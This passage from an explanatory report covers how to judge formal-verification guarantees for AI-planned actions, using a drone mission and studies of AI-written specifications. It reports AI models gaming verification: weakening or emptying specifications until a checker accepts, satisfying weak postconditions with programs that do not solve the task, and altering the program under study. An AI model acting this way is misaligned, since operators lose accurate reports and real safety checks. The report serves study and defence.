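The machine needs a safe state to wait in while the planner runs. SOTERIA's planner usually took less than three seconds per conversation turn, but the slowest 1% of turns took at least five to eight seconds with most models. A customer can wait that long, but a walking robot with 50 control steps a second would run at least 250 control steps in that time.

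A team can solve this in advance by having the checker confirm that every state in the plan has a safe way out. The repaired drone plan has this property in calm air, since the drone could fly home from any point and land with at least 35 units left. Some tasks have no such way out. If the Utah system refuses to renew a thyroid medicine, the patient may run out of tablets, so the refusal is safe only if a physician takes over in time.

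Undoing the last action is often impossible too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines what an agent can do when it doesn't know whether an action took effect, for instance because a payment service stopped responding. Retrying is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed, or if the service ignores duplicates. A compensating action, such as a refund, can also fail. Until someone determines whether the action took effect, the new plan has no reliable starting state.

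The new plan must also meet any obligations left over from the old one. If the agent opened a valve that it must later close, a checker that examines only the new plan won't detect that the valve still has to be closed. The checker needs the full record of what has already happened, which SOTERIA's monitor has.

Another problem is that software may change the domain model without an engineer's approval. The drone's monitor did this when it revised the estimates of the resources each flight would use during the mission. If software could also lower these estimates after a flight with a tailwind, it might justify a longer trip that fails when the wind turns. A sensible limit is to let software only widen the range of resource use that the plan must tolerate, since a plan that is safe over a wider range is also safe over the original one.

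Even a series of verified plans may never finish the mission. In gusty weather the drone could set out, turn back and recharge all day without breaking a rule. To rule this out, the checker would need some measure of progress from one plan to the next, or the operator would have to limit the number of attempts.

There is little evidence yet on how well verified re-planning works. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) finds that trusted guidance after a block helped some models complete more tasks safely. But few of the recovery plans in that study went through verification, so verification alone can't explain the improvement. Dantas and colleagues note that the guarantees of current monitors cover single steps or short stretches of a task, and rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important open problems.

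A cautious arrangement is already possible for the drone. The checker verifies the mission and a way home from every point. During the flight, the monitor updates the estimates of battery use and turns the drone back early if necessary. The language model writes a new plan only after the drone has landed.

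## Judging whether a claimed guarantee holds

An operator, insurer or regulator usually meets a guarantee as a phrase such as "formally verified" in a supplier's document. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people mean many different things by this phrase, and that formally verified systems can still have bugs. An assessor can find out what a particular claim covers in five steps:

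1. Write the guarantee as one sentence that includes every assumption.
2. List the trusted base.
3. Submit plans known to be bad, to test whether the specification rules anything out.
4. Find out who wrote the specification, the plan and the proof.
5. Ask what happens when each assumption fails.

### The claim as one sentence

Suppose the drone's supplier describes the repaired nine-step plan as "verified safe". Written out in full, the claim is:

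> If the drone takes off with 100 units of charge, no flight uses more than 25% above its listed charge, no inspection uses more than 5 units, recharging restores the charge to 100, and the drone carries out the nine steps in order, then it inspects all three pylons, finishes at base and has at least 20 units whenever it is at base.

The sentence no longer includes the word "safe" because the checker tested only the reserve and the goal. It doesn't cover people or no-fly zones, so the drone could fly low over a crowded footpath without violating the guarantee. Writing the sentence also shows which numbers are missing. A supplier who can't say how much extra consumption the plan tolerates has probably checked it only for calm air.

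### The trusted base

The drone's guarantee depends on several things that nobody has proved:

- the domain model, including the charge listed for each flight
- the formal version of the reserve rule
- the parser and the checker, plus any solver that covered the range of flight costs
- the battery gauge
- the software that turns "fly to P1" into motor commands

The assessor asks what evidence supports each entry. For example, the verified plan checkers described earlier don't handle numeric conditions, so the supplier probably used an unverified checker and should name its version. An incomplete list is a warning sign because faults can occur in parts that users rarely think about, like the memory error in Lean's runtime reported on kirancodes.me.

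The trusted base also depends on what the proof is about. A proof about source code leaves the compiler in the trusted base, because the compiler produces the file that the processor runs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about that file itself, which removes the compiler from the trusted base.

If the guarantee comes with a proof file, the assessor should also search it for axioms, which are statements that the proof uses without proving them. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by Sonny, presents seven small Lean files that all build successfully. One contains a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Lean's command for listing axioms exposed two of the six tricks. A third file bypassed Lean's core checker, which Sonny discovered only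 by replaying the proof. The other three passed every automated check, including one by a separate checker written in Rust, because they changed the definitions or types behind familiar symbols, which only a person who read those definitions would notice.

### Plans that ought to fail

A specification is empty if every plan satisfies it. This version of the reserve rule looks right but is empty:

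□(landed → charge ≥ 20)

The rule is "whenever the drone has landed, it has at least 20 units", which is what the operator wanted. But the domain model records the drone's location with the fact "base", and no action makes "landed" true. "If A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the rule holds in every state of every plan. Translating the formula back into prose would not reveal the problem, because the prose would match what the operator wanted.

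Test plans do reveal it. The table compares the correct landing rule with the empty one and with the earlier PDDL version, which covers only the last state:

| Test plan | Right verdict | □(base → charge ≥ 20) | Charge ≥ 20 in the last state | □(landed → charge ≥ 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The repaired plan | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| P1, P2, P3, base (lands with 10) | Reject | Reject | Reject | **Accept** |
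| The same route, then recharge | Reject | Reject | **Accept** | **Accept** |
| The repaired plan with P2 inspected five times (first landing with 15) | Reject | Reject | **Accept** | **Accept** |
| The repaired plan with P2 inspected four times (first landing with 20) | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

All three rules give the same result on the repaired plan, so a supplier who demonstrates only that plan has shown very little. The two plans that land with 15 and 20 test whether the limit is in the right place. The assessor also needs some good plans, because a rule that rejected everything would pass a test that contained only bad plans.

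Software engineers call the same idea mutation testing. They make small changes to a correct program and count how many of the changed versions, or mutants, the specification rejects. *MutDafny* (2025) did this for 794 programs written in Dafny, with 118,458 mutants, and the specifications rejected 82% of the mutants on average. A mutant that the specification accepts does not always reveal a weakness. Of 284 accepted mutants the researchers examined, 77 revealed a weak specification, 157 were equivalent to the original program, and 50 were inconclusive. Similarly, if the drone visits P2 before P1 on its first trip, it uses the same charge, so the checker is right to accept the change. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) keeps only mutants that fail the program's original tests. An assessor can apply a similar filter by having an expert confirm that each altered plan is bad.

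### How often AI-written specifications are weak

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, examined 14,936 specifications of Java programs that a verifier had accepted. Six language models had written about 95% of them, and two older tools had produced the rest. In 22.7% of cases the specification had no postcondition, meaning that it required nothing of the program's result. Only 35.6% of the specifications both fitted most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs. In another 5.6% of cases the model had changed the program it was supposed to describe. (These groups can overlap.)

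One example is a program that swaps capital and small letters. Its specification requires only that a small letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every small letter into Q would satisfy it.

The share of accepted specifications with no postcondition depended heavily on the prompts, at 2.6% with one set and 35.7% with another. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also old.

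The problem persisted with a newer model. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for 164 short programming tasks, ten times each. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. The model was following a worked example in the prompt, which the researchers had copied from an earlier project and which contained tests in place of a postcondition. The result is therefore poor evidence of what the model could do, but it shows that nearly all of a model's programs can pass verification with almost no check that they meet their specifications.

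Vempaty and colleagues propose an automatic check that takes less than 10 milliseconds and looks for a postcondition that refers to the specification. Their own software enforces this reference, yet 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on two other benchmarks. The check can't judge whether a condition is strong enough, and it rejects good conditions that a programmer wrote out directly. A similar check for the drone would look for facts, such as "landed", that appear in a rule but that no action can make true.

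An evaluation of Claude Code had much better results than the other studies. According to ScienceToStartup, it found "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of problems, and the benchmark's stricter automatic scoring accepted 81.3%. The difference suggests that how often specifications are weak depends heavily on what a team requests and rewards. An average from any of these studies is a poor guide to a particular supplier's specification, so the assessor still has to test it.

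### Who wrote the specification, the plan and the proof

The original drone mission, which covers all three pylons on one battery charge with a landing reserve of 20, is impossible. If a language model writes the rule, the plan and the proof, and retries until the checker accepts, any result that passes must have a weakened rule, because no plan can satisfy the correct one. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since the loop discards every attempt that uses the correct rule.

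The same effect appears on difficult but possible missions. Suppose 4% of a model's attempts contain an empty rule, which any plan satisfies, and only 5% of plans pass when the rule is correct. In 10,000 attempts, 400 plans pass because the rule is empty and 480 pass under a correct rule. About 45% of the accepted plans therefore have no guarantee, even though the model wrote 96% of the rules correctly.

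Training can strengthen a model's tendency to satisfy the verifier without solving the task. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a language model earned rewards when Dafny's verifier accepted its programs. When a postcondition was too weak, the model learned to satisfy it with a short program that did not solve the task. In other cases, it called an existing helper function that already produced the answer. A model that can also edit the specification can earn the reward even more easily.

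Errors are also harder to notice when one author writes the rule, the plan and the test plans, because all three can contain the same mistake. A model that interprets "reserve" as the charge at the end of the mission may write the last-state rule, a plan that satisfies it only by recharging after landing, and test plans that confirm both.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give a mathematical example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. A model had to formalize a deliberately wrong step, "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and Lean can prove the false step. The drone's "landed" rule has the same fault.

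Several defences help, and they catch different problems:

- **Freezing the specification.** The operator approves the rule and the domain model before anyone writes a plan, and the assessor later confirms that the checker used exactly those files. This prevents later weakening but doesn't help if the approved rule was already empty.
- **Separate authors.** Someone other than the plan's author writes the specification. A second language model may repeat the first one's misreading, and Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. At least one person who knows the purpose of the rule should therefore review it.
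- **Altered plans.** These test the specification whoever wrote it, provided that nobody derived the expected verdicts from the specification itself.
- **A search for axioms.** This finds unproved assumptions in the proof file but not misleading definitions.

In Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes the specification under human guidance, and other agents write the proofs. The approved specification is frozen, and a proof counts only if Lean's core checks it against that specification. The team applied the system to the encryption software of the messaging service Signal.

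There is also some evidence that altered cases help a model write better specifications. When Misu and colleagues gave coding agents feedback from such tests, all three agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen. *SpecRL* (2026) bases part of a model's training reward on the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects. An assessor should keep some test plans secret, since a model that has seen them all could write a rule that rejects only those plans.

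For a plan like the drone's, freezing the files and submitting altered plans seems the best way to start. Both steps take little effort. The altered plans test the approved rule, and freezing the files keeps it from changing afterwards.

### When an assumption fails

The last step goes through the assumptions in the one-sentence guarantee and the trusted base:

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | What happens next |
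| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights use at most 25% extra charge | Charge falls faster than predicted | The monitor sends the drone home early |
| Recharging restores 100 units | The gauge shows less before the second take-off | The drone stays at base |
| The drone follows the nine steps | The next command differs from the plan | The monitor blocks it or sends the drone home |
| The battery gauge is accurate | None during the flight | The drone may break the rule unnoticed |

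The gauge deserves the most attention, because the monitor relies on it too. If the gauge reads 20 units too high, the drone takes off with 80 and has 15 left at its first landing, though the display shows 35. The supplier needs a separate test of the gauge, such as a regular measured discharge of the battery on the ground.

### Where to look now that proofs are cheap

Until recently, writing the proof was often the most laborious part of producing a guarantee. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to do the same. The theorem fits on one line, so a reader can see what Claude proved without reading the proof.

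Few safety guarantees are that short, but people still don't need to read most of the text. The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and processor descriptions. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the trusted lines in 260 hours. Reading the proofs would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, and would add little because Lean has already checked them.

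#### Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company. The method is a useful test of the assessor's procedure because it made the specification unusually easy to get.

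The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how the researchers turned 239 of these tests into statements that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The project took a few weeks and, according to Keles, came to a billion lines of Rocq. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and patched bugs found during the work.

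The guarantee covers those 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. It assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, but most people run these libraries on other processors. A function that returned the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy the property, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the answer.

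By the standards of the five steps, this is still a strong claim. The fuzz tests existed before the proofs, so Claude could not choose a property to suit the proof. Anthropic is publishing trusted components that had been private, the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and the specifications that Claude could not prove. It has also invited others to verify the work. Almost everyone agrees that a program should not crash, but a reserve rule or a hospital's dosing policy has no such ready-made specification, so the few weeks are a poor estimate of how long a guarantee for a plan would take.

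#### The work that remains

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models and choosing assumptions. Their company sells this expertise, so they have a commercial interest in the view, but users report the same. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct's team found the trusted base harder to write than the proofs. Placing each English theorem next to its Lean version made the review much easier. The work also exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics, where the team had claimed a stronger privacy property for one of its protocols than the protocol has.

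The model of the system can be wrong even when the specification is right. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such formal models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real software. A language model could make the same mistake with the drone by writing a standard battery model from the planning literature instead of a model of the drone's own battery.

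Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. For the drone, an engineer can compare the charge the model predicts with the charge in past flight records. The engineer is likely to find more problems by spending an hour on this comparison or on the reserve rule than by spending it on a proof that Lean has accepted.

### How strong the research evidence is

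An assessor may also want to know whether the supplier's method has worked elsewhere. Most of the published evidence is weak. As mentioned earlier, Dantas and colleagues gave low ratings to seven of the field's nine main claims. They used GRADE, a system medical researchers developed for judging bodies of evidence. Its lowest rating, "very low", means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

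Each claim started at "high" and lost a level for each kind of weakness. All seven claims lost three levels for the same three reasons. The studies had limitations, such as testing only one family of models or not measuring variation between runs. They also used simulated or narrow tasks, and they were too few or too small to give a precise figure. For example, the claim that software can detect structural defects in an agent's workflow in under a second rests on one study of 18 workflows.

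The two claims rated "moderate" are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models write temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time. Neither claim shows that guarantees work. Both would drop a level under GRADE's own stricter guidelines, which start observational studies at "low".

These ratings apply to measurements, not theorems. Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C's tool calls stay within the rules, and that proof would not become more certain if another laboratory repeated the experiment. Other laboratories do need to repeat the measurements of how many tasks the agents completed, which buyers also care about.

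The review has weaknesses. One person did the main screening, and the team did not keep the individual records. When three of the researchers repeated the search in September 2026, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies. All three judged another 11 studies eligible, including the one on SafePilot, and ten of those had been available during the original search. The review's claim that no system gives a guarantee for an agent's whole task is therefore safest to read as applying only to the 38 studies. The original search also ended in May 2026, before some of the strongest results described here, though most of those results also come from single studies.

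#### What a convincing trial would measure

A better trial would compare two groups of real missions planned by the same language model. Both groups would receive simulation and expert review, and one would also receive a formal check. Beforehand, the team would freeze the specification and domain model and publish its planned analysis. People who had not written the rules would judge each flight, using separate instruments. This independent judging would avoid the problem in He and colleagues' test of SOTERIA, which measured violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforced.

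The trial would report:

- the share of all missions completed safely, with refused and abandoned missions counted as failures
- how many unsafe plans the checker accepted and how many safe ones it rejected
- the share of the operator's safety rules that the formal language could express
- how often an assumption failed, and whether the monitor detected it
- the labour needed to write and maintain the formal files, and the delay for each plan

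Dantas and colleagues recommend reporting the coverage of the rules, the safe success rate and the delay separately. A combined score could make a system look good because it is fast and breaks none of its rules, even if it can express only a few of the rules that matter.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose that without a formal check, one flight in 50 breaks the reserve. With 50 flights in each group, there is a 36% chance that the unchecked group has no violations, so the trial could easily miss a real benefit. With 1,000 flights in each group, the unchecked group would have about 20 violations, and a checked group with none would be strong evidence that the check helps. Other laboratories would then need to repeat the trial with different language models and machines, because a result from one drone and one model might not hold for others.
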